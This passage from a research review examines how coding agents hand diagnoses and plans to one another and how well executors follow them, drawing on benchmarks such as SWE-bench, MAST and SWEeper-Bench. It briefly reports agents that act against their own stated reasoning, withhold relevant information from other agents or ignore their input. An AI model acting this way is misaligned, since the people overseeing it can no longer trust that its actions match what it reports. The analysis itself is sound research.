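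One of DAIRA's cases is much like the shop bug. In SymPy, a mathematics library, a calculation with matrices crashed because an earlier step had produced plain zeros instead of zero matrices. SWE-agent converted the zeros in `blockmatrix.py`, where the crash occurred. DAIRA followed the recording back to `matadd.py` and corrected the code that produced the zeros.

### What agents use in bug reports written by people

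A cause chain explains a failure without proposing a fix. Bug reports written by people often describe what went wrong and sometimes also suggest a fix. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) labeled the contents of the 441 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified to find out which kinds of information are associated with successful repairs. They ran mini-SWE-agent on each report three times with each of three models, GPT-5-mini, MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

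Bruno and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. An agent with a 60% chance of success has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2 would double those odds to 3, a 75% chance. After adjusting for report length and bug difficulty, they found an odds ratio of 3.97 for reports with a suggested fix in code and 3.16 for those with one in words. These were the only kinds of information with a clear positive link to success. Agents also had higher odds of success with reports that identified the affected code, with odds ratios of 1.89 to 2.75, but those differences could be due to chance.

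Reports with suggested fixes may differ in other ways, such as having more knowledgeable authors. Bruno and colleagues therefore took the 65 reports that contained every main kind of information and removed one or more kinds at a time, while keeping the bug the same. An odds ratio below 1 means that removing the information made success less likely.

| Information removed | Odds ratio | Clear effect? |
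|---|---|---|
| Summary | 1.15 | No |
| Observed behavior | 0.87 | No |
| Reproduction steps and expected behavior | 0.82 | No |
| Affected code | 0.78 | No |
| Suggested fix | 0.65 | Yes |
| Affected code and suggested fix | 0.42 | Yes |
| Affected code, suggested fix, reproduction steps and expected behavior | 0.38 | Yes |

An odds ratio of 0.42 would lower an agent's chance of fixing a particular bug from 60% to about 39%. Without the affected code and the suggested fix, GPT-5-mini also took 15% more steps and MiniMax M2.5 took 23% more.

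Of the 114 suggested fixes that Bruno and colleagues compared with the developers' patches, 68 described the whole fix, 29 described part of it, 13 proposed an alternative and 4 were misleading. Removing a complete fix lowered the chance of success by 11%, while removing a partial one made no difference. So the agents benefited mainly when the reporter had already worked out the whole fix. This is much weaker evidence for adding a rough idea for a fix to a planner's diagnosis than for adding a complete one.

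### Does the executor use the explanation or the instruction?

The two studies seem to disagree. Agents did much better with FORECAST's chains, even though Smytzek and colleagues found no chain that stated the fix. In Bruno and colleagues' study, the fix was the most useful part of the report, and descriptions of the failure hardly mattered.

But Bruno and colleagues never tested a diagnosis. Their labels cover what happened, what should have happened, how to reproduce the bug, which code is affected and how to fix it, but not why the program fails. "The invoice page crashes" is observed behavior, and "return an empty list from `parse_items`" is a suggested fix. The sentence "`parse_items` returns None for an empty order, and `total` tries to loop over it" explains the failure and doesn't fit any label well. If the researchers had left such a sentence unlabeled, they would have deleted it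 from every version of the report. Their experiment therefore compares instructions with symptoms and can't show whether an explanation would have been as useful as an instruction.

The information removed in the two studies also differs in how easily an agent can recover it. An agent without the reproduction steps can often work them out from the rest of the report or from the code, but it would struggle to compare dozens of passing and failing runs call by call, as FORECAST does. Planners should probably prioritize findings that would take the executor a long time to repeat.

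Both studies suggest that locations are of limited use by themselves. *ORACLE-SWE*, the study that tested different kinds of information about a bug, supports this with locations taken from the developers' fixes. In its main experiment, *ORACLE-SWE* gave agents perfect information of one kind at a time and told them to trust it completely. On SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench Pro, the exact place to edit helped less than three other kinds of information did:

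- The most useful was a reproduction test, complete with its code and the command to run it.
- Execution context, the sequence of function calls that led to the failure, came next.
- API usage, meaning the function calls that the developers' fix added or changed, helped about as much as execution context.

On SWE-bench Verified, the place to edit ranked second, behind the reproduction test.

Execution context is part of an explanation, and API usage is close to an instruction. They helped about equally, which suggests that agents can use either, although neither is a pure example of its kind. When a failing test produced no useful crash record, *ORACLE-SWE* recorded the function calls at the place where the developers had made their fix, which could also reveal the fix's location.

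*ORACLE-SWE* also ranks the reproduction test first, while Bruno and colleagues found no clear effect from removing reproduction steps. A test gives an agent more than a set of steps does, because the agent can run it after each edit and keep correcting the patch until it passes. *ORACLE-SWE* also used the same tests for scoring, so an agent that passed them had already met half of the scoring rule. A planner that reproduces a bug should hand over the test itself, not just a description of it.

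An executor may not need a finished diagnosis if it can see both the correct and the incorrect behavior. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) tests this on programs that stop working after an update to a library they rely on. Its system, BBCFixer, shows the agent where runs with the old and new library versions first differ, along with the related changes in the library. BBCFixer was the only variant tested that beat the plain agent on every measure with both models. Because the agent can see what the library used to do, it can restore that behavior without identifying the exact change that broke the program.

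A record can also combine an explanation with an instruction. In *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote the root cause, a solution idea, the reason for suspicion, related code and the likely effect on tests for each suspected location. Adding these findings raised the resolve rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points across ten pairings of agent and model. That is much less than FORECAST's gain, but SHERLOC works only from the bug report and the source code, without running any tests. The average gain is for the whole record, so it can't be credited to the root cause or the solution idea alone.

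On this evidence, executors use whichever part of the diagnosis saves them the most work. They can carry out a complete fix with little diagnosis of their own, and can often work out a fix from an ordered account of the failure. An explanation also helps when the instruction is poor, because the executor can check the instruction against it. For example, if the record explains where a `None` came from, an executor instructed to "handle None in the caller" can determine that a guard there won't correct the cause.

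### A wrong diagnosis that looks right

Giving the agent another bug's chain did no measurable harm in the FORECAST experiment, but the mistake was easy to ignore. An agent that reads a report about an empty order can tell that a chain about currency conversion doesn't match it. A real planner's mistakes are more likely to fit the report. For example, the planner might blame `basket.py`, which does handle the `None`. Smytzek and colleagues note that they didn't test a related but misleading diagnosis.

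A believable but wrong diagnosis can mislead a coding agent. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) had a language model read a bug report and its correct fix, then write a believable explanation that gave the wrong cause. This explanation was inserted partway through a coding agent's run. Some agents resisted it and based their plans on the correct information. Others spent time on the wrong function without fully accepting the explanation. In one run, the agent found evidence that contradicted the false diagnosis but still edited the function named in it.

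Tamoyan and colleagues also found a link between poor diagnoses and failed repairs. They had a language model rate SHERLOC's findings from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with the results of one agent, OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent resolved 75.9% of the issues with findings rated above 4. With findings rated 2 or lower, it did worse than the 61.6% it scored without any findings. But the 61.6% appears to be an average over all the issues, and issues with poor findings are probably harder. The agent may therefore have done worse on them partly because the bugs were difficult, and not only because the findings were harmful.

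A better test has the same agent try to fix the same bug with a good diagnosis, a poor one and none. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) includes such a test for distributed systems, programs that run on several computers at once. The test covers only six bugs, with 18 attempts for each kind of diagnosis, and measures whether the agent edited the right file and block of code. A larger test that also checked whether the patches worked would show how often a wrong but convincing diagnosis from the planner keeps the executor from fixing a bug it could have fixed alone.

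## Do executors follow the plan they are given?

A diagnosis that reaches the executor intact is still wasted if the executor doesn't act on it. Coding agents follow written plans only loosely. They skip, reorder and add steps, and sometimes get better results by doing so. But most of the measurements concern general instructions, such as "reproduce the bug, then fix it", which are the same for every bug and contain no diagnosis.

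The largest study is *From Plan to Action*, in which Liu and colleagues analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent. They used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and the 24-billion-parameter coding model Devstral-small, mainly on 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They ran the agents with the standard plan (navigation, reproduction, patch and validation), six variations of it, and no plan.

### How the compliance score works

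A program labels each action with a phase. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it. Other actions, such as running the project's existing tests, fall outside the standard plan. Two people labeled 320 actions by hand, and their labels almost always matched the program's.

The score combines three fractions:

- Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once.
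- Order is the largest number of planned phases that first occurred in the right sequence, divided by the number of planned phases.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases, planned or unplanned. It falls when the agent does something outside the plan.

Compliance = ∛(coverage × order × fidelity)

In two of the paper's examples, the agent did not resolve the issue. In the first, it covered all four phases but wrote its reproduction test before it read the code. Coverage and fidelity are both 1. Only navigation was out of place, so order is 3/4, and the score is ∛0.75, or about 0.91. In the second, the agent read some code, edited it and submitted, without reproducing the bug or validating the patch. Coverage is 2/4, and so is order, because missing phases count as out of place. Fidelity is 1, and the score is ∛0.25, or about 0.63.

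The formula counts a skipped phase twice, once in coverage and once in order. It also penalizes some useful extra steps. An agent that completes all four phases in order and then runs the project's existing tests has a fidelity of 4/5 and scores 0.93, barely more than the agent that started in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues consider those tests useful and call the standard plan incomplete without them, so a lower score doesn't always mean worse work.

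### Which models kept to the plan

Devstral-small followed the phases in order but often ran existing tests as well. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but it frequently omitted phases or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the plan. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction on easier issues, where the report often contained enough information to find the bug, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones.

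All the models except Devstral-small tended to skip the reproduction phase. This makes diagnosis harder, because a failing run lets the agent see the condition that triggers the bug.

Resolved runs had higher compliance scores than unresolved ones for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032), and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3's resolved runs also scored higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, the unresolved runs scored slightly higher, though this could also be due to chance (p = 0.285). GPT-5 mini followed the plan most closely on the hard issues, which it was also more likely to fail, and this would explain such a reversal.

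For the other models, failure may be part of the reason some runs scored low on following the plan. A run that goes wrong early might end before it reaches validation, which would lower its score. The comparison alone therefore can't show that following the plan made the agents succeed.

On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. The agents gave up on reproduction tests early and relied more on existing tests. The DeepSeek models often went back and forth between reading and editing without reaching validation. Harder issues probably make agents depart from the plan more, but this result comes from only 31 issues. Liu and colleagues started with 266 and kept those that at least one of the models had resolved with the standard plan, which excluded the hardest ones.

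### What happened when the plan changed

Changing the plan is a better test of whether it matters. The table compares each changed plan with the standard plan on SWE-bench Verified for three of the models.

| Plan given to the agent | Effect on the number of issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, many fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Reproduction removed | Fewer for all three |
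| Validation removed | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3, and a smaller loss for Devstral-small than without reproduction |
| Existing tests added near the start and at the end | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Almost no change |
| Patch moved ahead of reproduction | From 191 to 196 for DeepSeek-V3, moderately fewer for the other two |
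| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More for all three |

DeepSeek-R1 also did much worse without a plan, but its other results are hard to interpret. With several of the altered plans, it began writing tool calls in the wrong format and continued until the scaffold ended the run. This happened on 349 issues when the plan left out reproduction, and on 413 when the plan only added a summary at the end. A final summary can't make a bug harder to diagnose, so these failures probably have little to do with planning.

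Surprisingly, executors generally did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fell back on a workflow from their training that resembles the standard one. When the plan omitted only reproduction, they reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan, apparently because they took the omission as an instruction to skip that step. GPT-5 mini relied heavily on validation to catch and correct its bad patches, and without that phase it tended to submit them too early.

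The same could happen when a planner hands its plan to an executor. If the planner writes "open `parser.py`, change the return value, submit", the executor might skip checks it would otherwise have made. Liu and colleagues didn't test plans for specific bugs, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

Agents also did not always follow changes to the plan. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small usually still reproduced the bug first. Its order score on resolved issues was 0.75, the same score an agent gets for keeping the old order. DeepSeek-V3 adopted the new order more often and resolved five more issues, but that gain was probably due to chance. On the issues where repeated runs with the standard plan always had the same outcome, its success rate was 38.3% with the standard plan and 38% with the new order.

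### When ignoring the plan helped

Every model resolved some issues only when it had no plan. GPT-5 mini resolved 34 such issues, Devstral-small 28, DeepSeek-V3 23 and DeepSeek-R1 11. Most of these were due to random variation between runs. When Liu and colleagues counted only issues with stable outcomes, the totals fell to 4 for GPT-5 mini, 16 for Devstral-small, 4 for DeepSeek-V3 and 7 for DeepSeek-R1.

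They read these runs and found the same problem with all four models. The standard plan told the agent to reproduce the bug first, and the agent wrote an incorrect test. It then patched the code repeatedly but never got the test to pass. Without a plan, the agent skipped reproduction and wrote the correct patch. For the same reason, removing only the reproduction phase let the agent fix some issues that it had failed to fix with the full plan.

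In the shop program, an agent might write a test that expects an empty order to produce a blank invoice. The correct edit, `return []`, gives a total of 0, so it fails this test. The agent would conclude that its fix was wrong and replace it with a worse one. An agent without the test could submit the correct edit.

Another explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that the model may have memorized the developers' fix, in which case a bad test only hinders it.

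A wrong test could be even more harmful in a handoff record. The executor wouldn't have the planner's basis for expecting a blank invoice, and it would have less reason to question the planner's test than one it had written itself. A planner that hands over a reproduction test should therefore quote the part of the bug report that supports the expected result.

### Reminders and advice

Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps so that agents wouldn't lose track of it in a long context, and the success rate of all four models rose. The reminders raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, but the other three models complied about as much as before, so their gains must have come from something the compliance score doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues think the reminders stopped agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories. A scaffold could repeat a planner's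 diagnosis to the executor just as easily, but this experiment repeated only the general plan.

Unlike a reminder, which repeats text that someone has already checked, fresh advice can be wrong, and giving it on a fixed schedule can do damage. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LivePlan, which uses fixed rules to detect ten kinds of trouble in SWE-agent's runs, such as skipping validation or repeating an action. When it detects one, LivePlan gives the agent a standard message or asks a stronger model for advice about the next step. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Pro's Python issues that each version resolved. The last column shows a method called SAGE, in which the stronger model read a complete earlier run and wrote a new plan for a second attempt.

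| Executor | No advice | Advice every five steps | Advice when a rule detects trouble | New plan from an earlier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% | 18.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% | 50.4% |

Scheduled advice helped overall, but it caused more failures than LivePlan on issues that the executor had resolved alone. The three executors failed on 16, 11 and 17 of these issues with scheduled advice, compared with 2, 2 and 7 with LivePlan. Some of these failures are random, because runs vary. In one failed run, DeepSeek-V3 had just opened the faulty code when the advisor, following its schedule, wrongly told it to keep exploring. By the time the advisor suggested a patch, DeepSeek-V3 had decided to stop.

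### Plans that agents write themselves

An agent might keep more closely to a plan it wrote for the task at hand than to standard instructions. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified, two collections of web tasks, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B under three conditions:

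1. The agent chose one action at a time and had no written plan.
2. The model first wrote a plan, which went into the context of the same step-by-step agent.
3. The model chose a type of plan, and an ordinary program then passed the task to an executor built to carry out that type.

The four types were a fixed list of steps, a list that the agent revises as it goes, a set of subgoals for separate workers, and several competing plans, with a judge picking the best result.

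For the second condition, a program compared the agent's actions with its plan. A run kept to the plan if every step that the program could check happened in the planned order, with other actions allowed in between. On SWE-bench, 25.4% of runs with DeepSeek, 23.5% with Qwen and 12.1% with Gemma did so. The Gemma result is below the range of 22% to 45% that the paper's abstract gives for three benchmarks including SWE-bench. The plans averaged only about five steps. When they had six or seven, the share of runs that kept to the plan fell to between 4.1% and 15.5%.

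The program's judgments are not very reliable, though. Oota and colleagues compared them with those of two people on 100 ALFWorld runs, using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 and 0.34 between the program and each person, and only 0.35 between the two people. The phase labels in *From Plan to Action* had a kappa of 0.99, but deciding whether an action carries out a particular step of a plan is much harder than seeing whether it edits the code. The low agreement makes the exact percentages doubtful, although long plans clearly fared worse than short ones.

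A plan in the context also made little difference to the number of SWE-bench issues that the agents resolved.

| Model | No plan | Plan in context | Executor built for subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% |

The last column seems to be strong evidence for making an agent follow its plan, though following the plan may not account for the whole gain. The subgoal executor also divides the work among several workers, and it was the best of the four types on this benchmark. An executor that starts every step also may not finish them all. On ALFWorld, where Oota and colleagues counted completed steps, the subgoal executor finished the whole plan in only 30% to 41% of tasks.

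These results matter for anyone who approves a plan before an agent starts work, because the agent may not follow it. They are less informative about diagnosis, because the model wrote its plan at the start, apparently from the task description, so the plan could hardly contain findings from an investigation.

### Does the executor act on the diagnosis of a particular bug?

Compliance with a general plan doesn't show whether an executor followed the planner's diagnosis. In the shop bug, suppose the planner tells two agents that `parse_items` is at fault. The first reads `invoice.py`, writes a failing test for an empty order, adds the guard to `total` and runs the test again. It has ignored the diagnosis and patched only the symptom, but it gets a perfect compliance score because it followed every phase. The second reads `parser.py`, corrects `parse_items` and submits without testing anything,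 so it scores 0.63 even though it made the proper fix.

Plan-following also has to be judged separately from plan quality. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) use language models to score each one, because an agent can strictly follow a plan that doesn't solve the problem. They couldn't score plan-following on their SWE-bench runs because the agent they used there never wrote out an explicit plan. A system with separate planner and executor agents would be easier to study, because what the planner hands to the executor is already in writing.

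A direct test would compare runs with a correct diagnosis, a false one and none for the same bug, as *DistDebug-Bench* did, but would count how often the patch changes the function that the diagnosis blames. If the executor corrected `parse_items` in 80 of 100 runs with the correct diagnosis and in 50 of 100 without one, the diagnosis would account for 30 of the 80 corrections. A good executor would check a false diagnosis that blamed `basket.py` and reject it, so the ideal executor would not always follow the diagnosis it is given.

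No published study seems to have done all of this with a separate planner and executor. Smytzek and colleagues varied the diagnosis in their FORECAST experiment but counted fixed bugs, and a fixed bug doesn't prove that the agent followed the diagnosis.

SAGE comes closer, because its plans are about particular bugs. The plans often named exact lines or code to insert, and these details were often wrong. According to the LivePlan study by Liu and colleagues, the executors tended to follow them anyway. One plan told Gemini 2.5 Flash to add a class to a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and stopped without a patch, on an issue it had resolved before. So an agent that ignores a general phase may still follow a specific but false instruction. This conclusion comes from reading individual runs, and nobody has counted how often it happens.

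Executors can also abandon correct advice. In one LivePlan run, the advisor named all five parts of the right fix. MiniMax-M2.5 followed some of the advice, but later reversed a correct edit it had decided was a mistake and submitted an incomplete patch. The model had resolved the same issue without advice.

The best evidence that agents act on specific information comes from a study of single agents. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of four open models on 100 SWE-bench Pro issues. The agents produced 188 failed patches, and the researchers traced 127 of them to false claims in the agents' reasoning, 182 claims in total. For each claim, they replayed the run to just before submission, sent the agent a correction, and asked it to revise the patch.

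The agent fixed the defect linked to the claim in 162 of the 182 replays, or 89%. The revisions changed a median of 13 lines, compared with 101 in the original patches. The two newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, fixed the linked defect every time. The older DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 77% of its replays and sometimes resubmitted the same patch. Only 21 of the 182 replays resolved the whole issue. The rest failed mostly because other defects remained or the tests didn't check the corrected behavior.

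This shows that current models can turn one correct statement about a program into the right edit. But the conditions were much easier than at a normal handoff. The agent still had its full context, the correction came from people who had already worked out a fix, and it came as a direct request to revise. Wang and colleagues didn't send any false corrections, so the experiment doesn't test whether the agents would have checked them. Few of the 182 claims were complete diagnoses. Only 2 were about where the existing code fell short, the category that includes the cause of a bug. Another 69 were about how the existing code behaves, which is often part of a diagnosis, and nearly all the rest were about what the task required or whether a proposed fix would work.

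In the other 61 failed runs, the researchers found no false claim directly linked to a defect. Some of these agents reasoned correctly but then made an edit that didn't match their reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, listed `solr_update` among the functions it needed to move to a new file. It deleted the function from the old file and imported it from the new one, but never added it to the new file. An agent can therefore fail to act on its own conclusion even when it does both the reasoning and the editing in the same context.

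Wang and colleagues recommend checking for this in both directions, by tracing each edit back to the reasoning behind it and each conclusion forward to the patch. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes RETRACE, a system that does a similar check. It infers what problem the finished patch appears to solve, compares that with the original issue and the agent's reasoning, and sends any mismatch back to the agent for revision. In a role-split system, the same check could compare the patch with the planner's diagnosis. It would catch an executor that received the explanation about `parse_items` but still added a guard to `total`, though it wouldn't catch a planner that had blamed the wrong function.

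## Where does the diagnosis get lost between agents?

A single agent can also lose a diagnosis, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did with `solr_update`, so a handoff is responsible only for losses beyond those a single agent would have anyway. We therefore first need to know how often one agent, working in one context, finds a bug's root cause and still fails to fix it.

### The loss inside a single agent

*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. Its 200 tasks come from real bug fixes in 200 open-source web applications. The agent gets the source code, a running copy of the application, a browser, and a one-sentence request that names part of the product, such as board sharing. It gets no bug report, so it has to find the bug before fixing it. Another agent then follows written steps in the browser to check that the bug is gone and that nearby features still work.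 The best of the 15 agents tested, Grok 4.6 in the Cursor coding tool, passed 59.0% of the tasks.

Yao and colleagues divided each run into five stages. They counted a run toward a stage only if it had also reached every earlier one, and they averaged the share of runs that reached each stage over 14 agents.

| Stage | Share of all runs | Share of runs that reached the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
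| Found the feature that contains the bug | 75.4% | |
| Identified the faulty behavior | 50.0% | 66% |
| Identified the root cause | 43.8% | 88% |
| Fixed the bug | 41.0% | 94% |
| Also kept nearby features working | 40.8% | over 99% |

Once an agent had the root cause, it fixed the bug about 94% of the time. More runs failed because the agent got the cause wrong. In SearXNG, a search engine, GLM 5.3 Flash attributed garbled ampersands in the search suggestions to the browser's encoding of the query, but the fault was in how the server escaped HTML. The few failures after a correct diagnosis included incomplete fixes like those in the FORECAST experiment. In EverShop, an online shop system, GLM 5.3 Flash corrected the default stock in an editor but left out the API field that supplies the quantity.

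The 94% depends on the judgment of a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which read each run alongside a description of the bug based on the developers' fix and decided whether the agent had identified the feature, the faulty behavior and the root cause. Only the last two stages were checked with tests. The model presumably also saw the edit, and may have credited an agent with a diagnosis because the edit was right. That would make diagnosis and repair look more closely linked than they are.

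The judge may also have erred in the other direction. The published pass rates of any 14 of the 15 agents average between 47% and 49%, but only 40.8% of runs reached the last stage. So in roughly six to eight of every 100 runs, the agent passed both tests although the judge had not credited it with every earlier stage. Either the judge missed some correct diagnoses, or some agents fixed the bug without one. Yao and colleagues checked the browser tests several times on buggy and repaired versions of each application, but they report no check of the stage judgments.

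These bugs were also easy to fix once found. When five of the agents got a description of the faulty behavior, each passed about 96% of the tasks, compared with 35.0% to 51.5% without it. A single agent would probably fail more often to turn a correct diagnosis into a working fix when a bug needs changes in several files.

Even so, the figure gives a rough baseline. Suppose a planner correctly diagnosed 100 bugs of this kind and its executor fixed 80 of them. A single agent would have fixed about 94, so we could attribute about 14 of the 20 failures to the handoff. Nobody seems to have published such a count for a role-split system, but individual cases show how a handoff can go wrong.

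### Four ways to lose a diagnosis at the handoff

The planner's summary may keep the bug's location but omit its mechanism, as "Handle None in the caller" does for the shop bug. In the FORECAST experiment, locations alone helped the patching agent very little. A planner may leave out the mechanism because it doesn't take into account what the executor can't see. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, lets one Devin manage others, and *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that agents wrongly assumed they shared state with the agents under them. A planner that has just read `parse_items` can easily write "fix the return value" as if the executor had read it too.

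Handoffs also tend to omit the hypotheses the planner rejected. Suppose the planner first suspects `basket.py`, checks it, and finds that it only passes the value along. If the handoff record leaves this out, the executor may repeat the check, or it may notice the same suspicious line and edit it. The evidence for this loss is thin. Rhodes, in *Critique of blind multi-agent coding workflows*, complains that coding setups rarely keep structured logs of what an agent tried and rejected, but this is a personal blog post with no measurements. The best documented part is that a Claude Code subagent returns only its final message, so the next agent learns of a hypothesis the subagent ruled out only if the subagent wrote it down. Yan describes a related problem at Cognition, where agents didn't by default send their manager messages to pass on to the rest of the team.

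The executor can also misread an ambiguous instruction. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) says that in 2024 it was common, including at Cognition, to have a large model explain an edit and a small model make it, much like Aider's architect mode. The small model often misinterpreted slight ambiguities in the explanation and made the wrong edit. By mid-2025, according to Yan, a single model more often decided on the edit and applied it in one action. Newer executors should misread less, but they still can't resolve an ambiguity from the instruction alone. If "the caller" could mean either of two functions, the executor has to ask, look at the code or guess. iSWE's editing agent can't ask, and it sees only the code that the localization agent selected.

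Finally, the executor may accept a wrong diagnosis because it lacks the evidence to doubt it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a clear case in a pipeline of agents that estimated the probabilities of events. On one question, the later stages committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had supplied any substantial evidence. In bug repair, BOAD's main agent did something similar when it built on a sub-agent's mistake.

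This last loss differs from the others because the record can reach the next agent intact, but without the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. Even an agent that has the evidence can misdiagnose the bug. In one SWEeper-Bench task, a shared project board never appears in the recipient's sidebar. Claude Opus 5, working alone, saw the empty sidebar and concluded that the behavior was intended, because the project's existing tests expected no update there.

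### What the MAST study counted

The most widely used count of failures between agents comes from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by closely reading 150 runs. Their annotators agreed well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88. With help from a language model, they then extended the labels to what they report as more than 1,600 runs from seven systems.

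MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. The six kinds of misalignment between agents make up about 32% of the failures counted.

| Kind of misalignment | What the agent does | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch of reasoning and action | Acts against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task derailment | Drifts away from its task | 7.4% |
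| No request for clarification | Goes ahead although something is unclear | 6.8% |
| Conversation reset | Starts the conversation over without good reason | 2.2% |
| Ignored input | Disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| Information withholding | Fails to share something relevant | 0.8% |

Some of this third of failures can occur without a handoff. The largest kind needs no second agent, as the `solr_update` case shows, and an agent working alone can also drift from its task. The three kinds closest to a lost diagnosis are failing to ask for clarification, ignoring input and withholding information, which add up to 9.5%.

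That smaller figure may be too low, though. To label information as withheld, a reader has to notice that it is missing from a message, which is harder than noticing a wrong statement. MAST also puts some handoff failures in its verification group. For example, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* classes its forecasting case as inadequate output checking, which is in that group, although one agent passed a baseless finding to another.

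The labels also don't establish why a run failed. Cemri and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in successful runs, so an agent can repeat a step or ignore a message and still complete the task.

Only part of MAST's data concerns code, and less of it concerns bugs. Of the seven systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev write new programs from a description, while HyperAgent repairs existing ones. A team that writes a new program has no failure to diagnose at the start, so most of MAST's evidence about misalignment comes from work in which no planner handed a diagnosis to an executor.

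Later work adds that agents can fail to use information they have already received. *ToMAS* (2026), a small benchmark built from MAST's misalignment group, describes agents that exchange messages but often fail to combine what each of them knows. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a newer classification of communication failures, but it covers only failed runs in which agents deliberated over several rounds. Agents in those runs could still get the rest of an incomplete message later, which an executor can't do if it receives a single record and can't reply.

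*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST taxonomy to agents that carry out investigations and reported how often each kind of failure occurred "across our trajectories". The shares are the same as MAST's own, so they can't be treated as a second measurement that confirms MAST's findings.

### Cognition's argument for sharing everything

If summaries lose information, one remedy is to avoid summarizing. Yan argues for this in a 2025 post, using two principles. The first is to share full agent traces, the complete record of what an agent read, did and wrote, rather than just individual messages. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

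In Yan's example, a main agent is asked to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird and gives the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second builds a bird that doesn't look or move like the original, and the main agent has to combine them. Yan thinks sending both subagents the original request wouldn't be enough, because in a real product the main agent has usually had a long conversation and called several tools before dividing the work, and any of those details could change what a subtask means. Even with full traces of earlier work, two subagents working at the same time can't see each other's choices. Yan therefore advises developers to rule out by default any design that breaks either principle, and to start with a single agent in one continuous context.

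In the shop bug, a planner that recommends `return []` has also implicitly decided that an empty order is valid and that no other code relies on getting `None`. An executor that sees only the instruction doesn't know the planner made these decisions. If it finds a comment in `basket.py` about `None` values, it may reasonably keep the old return value and add a guard.

*why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025), an outside account of Cognition's position, takes the principle further. It compares the loss to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as people whisper it along a line. To prevent this loss, it recommends that a subagent see everything the main agent saw, along with the full history of its actions.

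Yan supported the argument with experience and examples but gave no measurements. The argument was also mainly about agents that write in parallel. A planner and an executor take turns, so they don't make conflicting choices at the same moment, and the first principle matters more for them than the second. Yan allowed one exception for very long tasks, in which a separate model compresses the history into key details, events and decisions. That compressed history is in effect a handoff record, and Yan warned that it is hard to get right.

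### The replies, and what Cognition says now

*evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, a post in an online community for AI developers, disputes that the next agent needs the full trace, since the output of one subtask may be all the context the next one needs. This is true when the output is complete. A diagnosis that names the faulty function, the trigger and the path to the crash may well be enough to write the patch, but the executor then depends on how well the planner records it.

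Another reply came from LangChain, which makes software for building agents. Anthropic had described its own multi-agent research system the day after Yan's post appeared, and the two companies seemed to contradict each other, but LangChain argued that they largely agreed. According to the summary in Plushcap's *how and when to build multi agent systems*, reading is easier than writing to split among agents working in parallel. On that view, a planner that only reads and a single executor that writes are fairly safe from conflicting edits, but the executor still has to learn what the planner read.

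Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, asks whether the parts of a task contain decisions that depend on each other. A research system can look up the board members of a hundred companies separately because no search needs the result of another, but the parts of a game have to match. By this test, diagnosis and patching are highly dependent, since the right edit follows from the cause of the bug. Floyd's distinction explains the disagreement between the two companies better than the distinction between reading and writing does, and it gives less support for splitting bug repair.

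Yan's position has since changed. In the 2026 post, Yan still objects to swarms of agents that write in parallel, but reports that Cognition now uses several agents successfully when only one of them writes and the others contribute "intelligence rather than actions". Two examples in the post suggest opposite conclusions about how much context agents should share.

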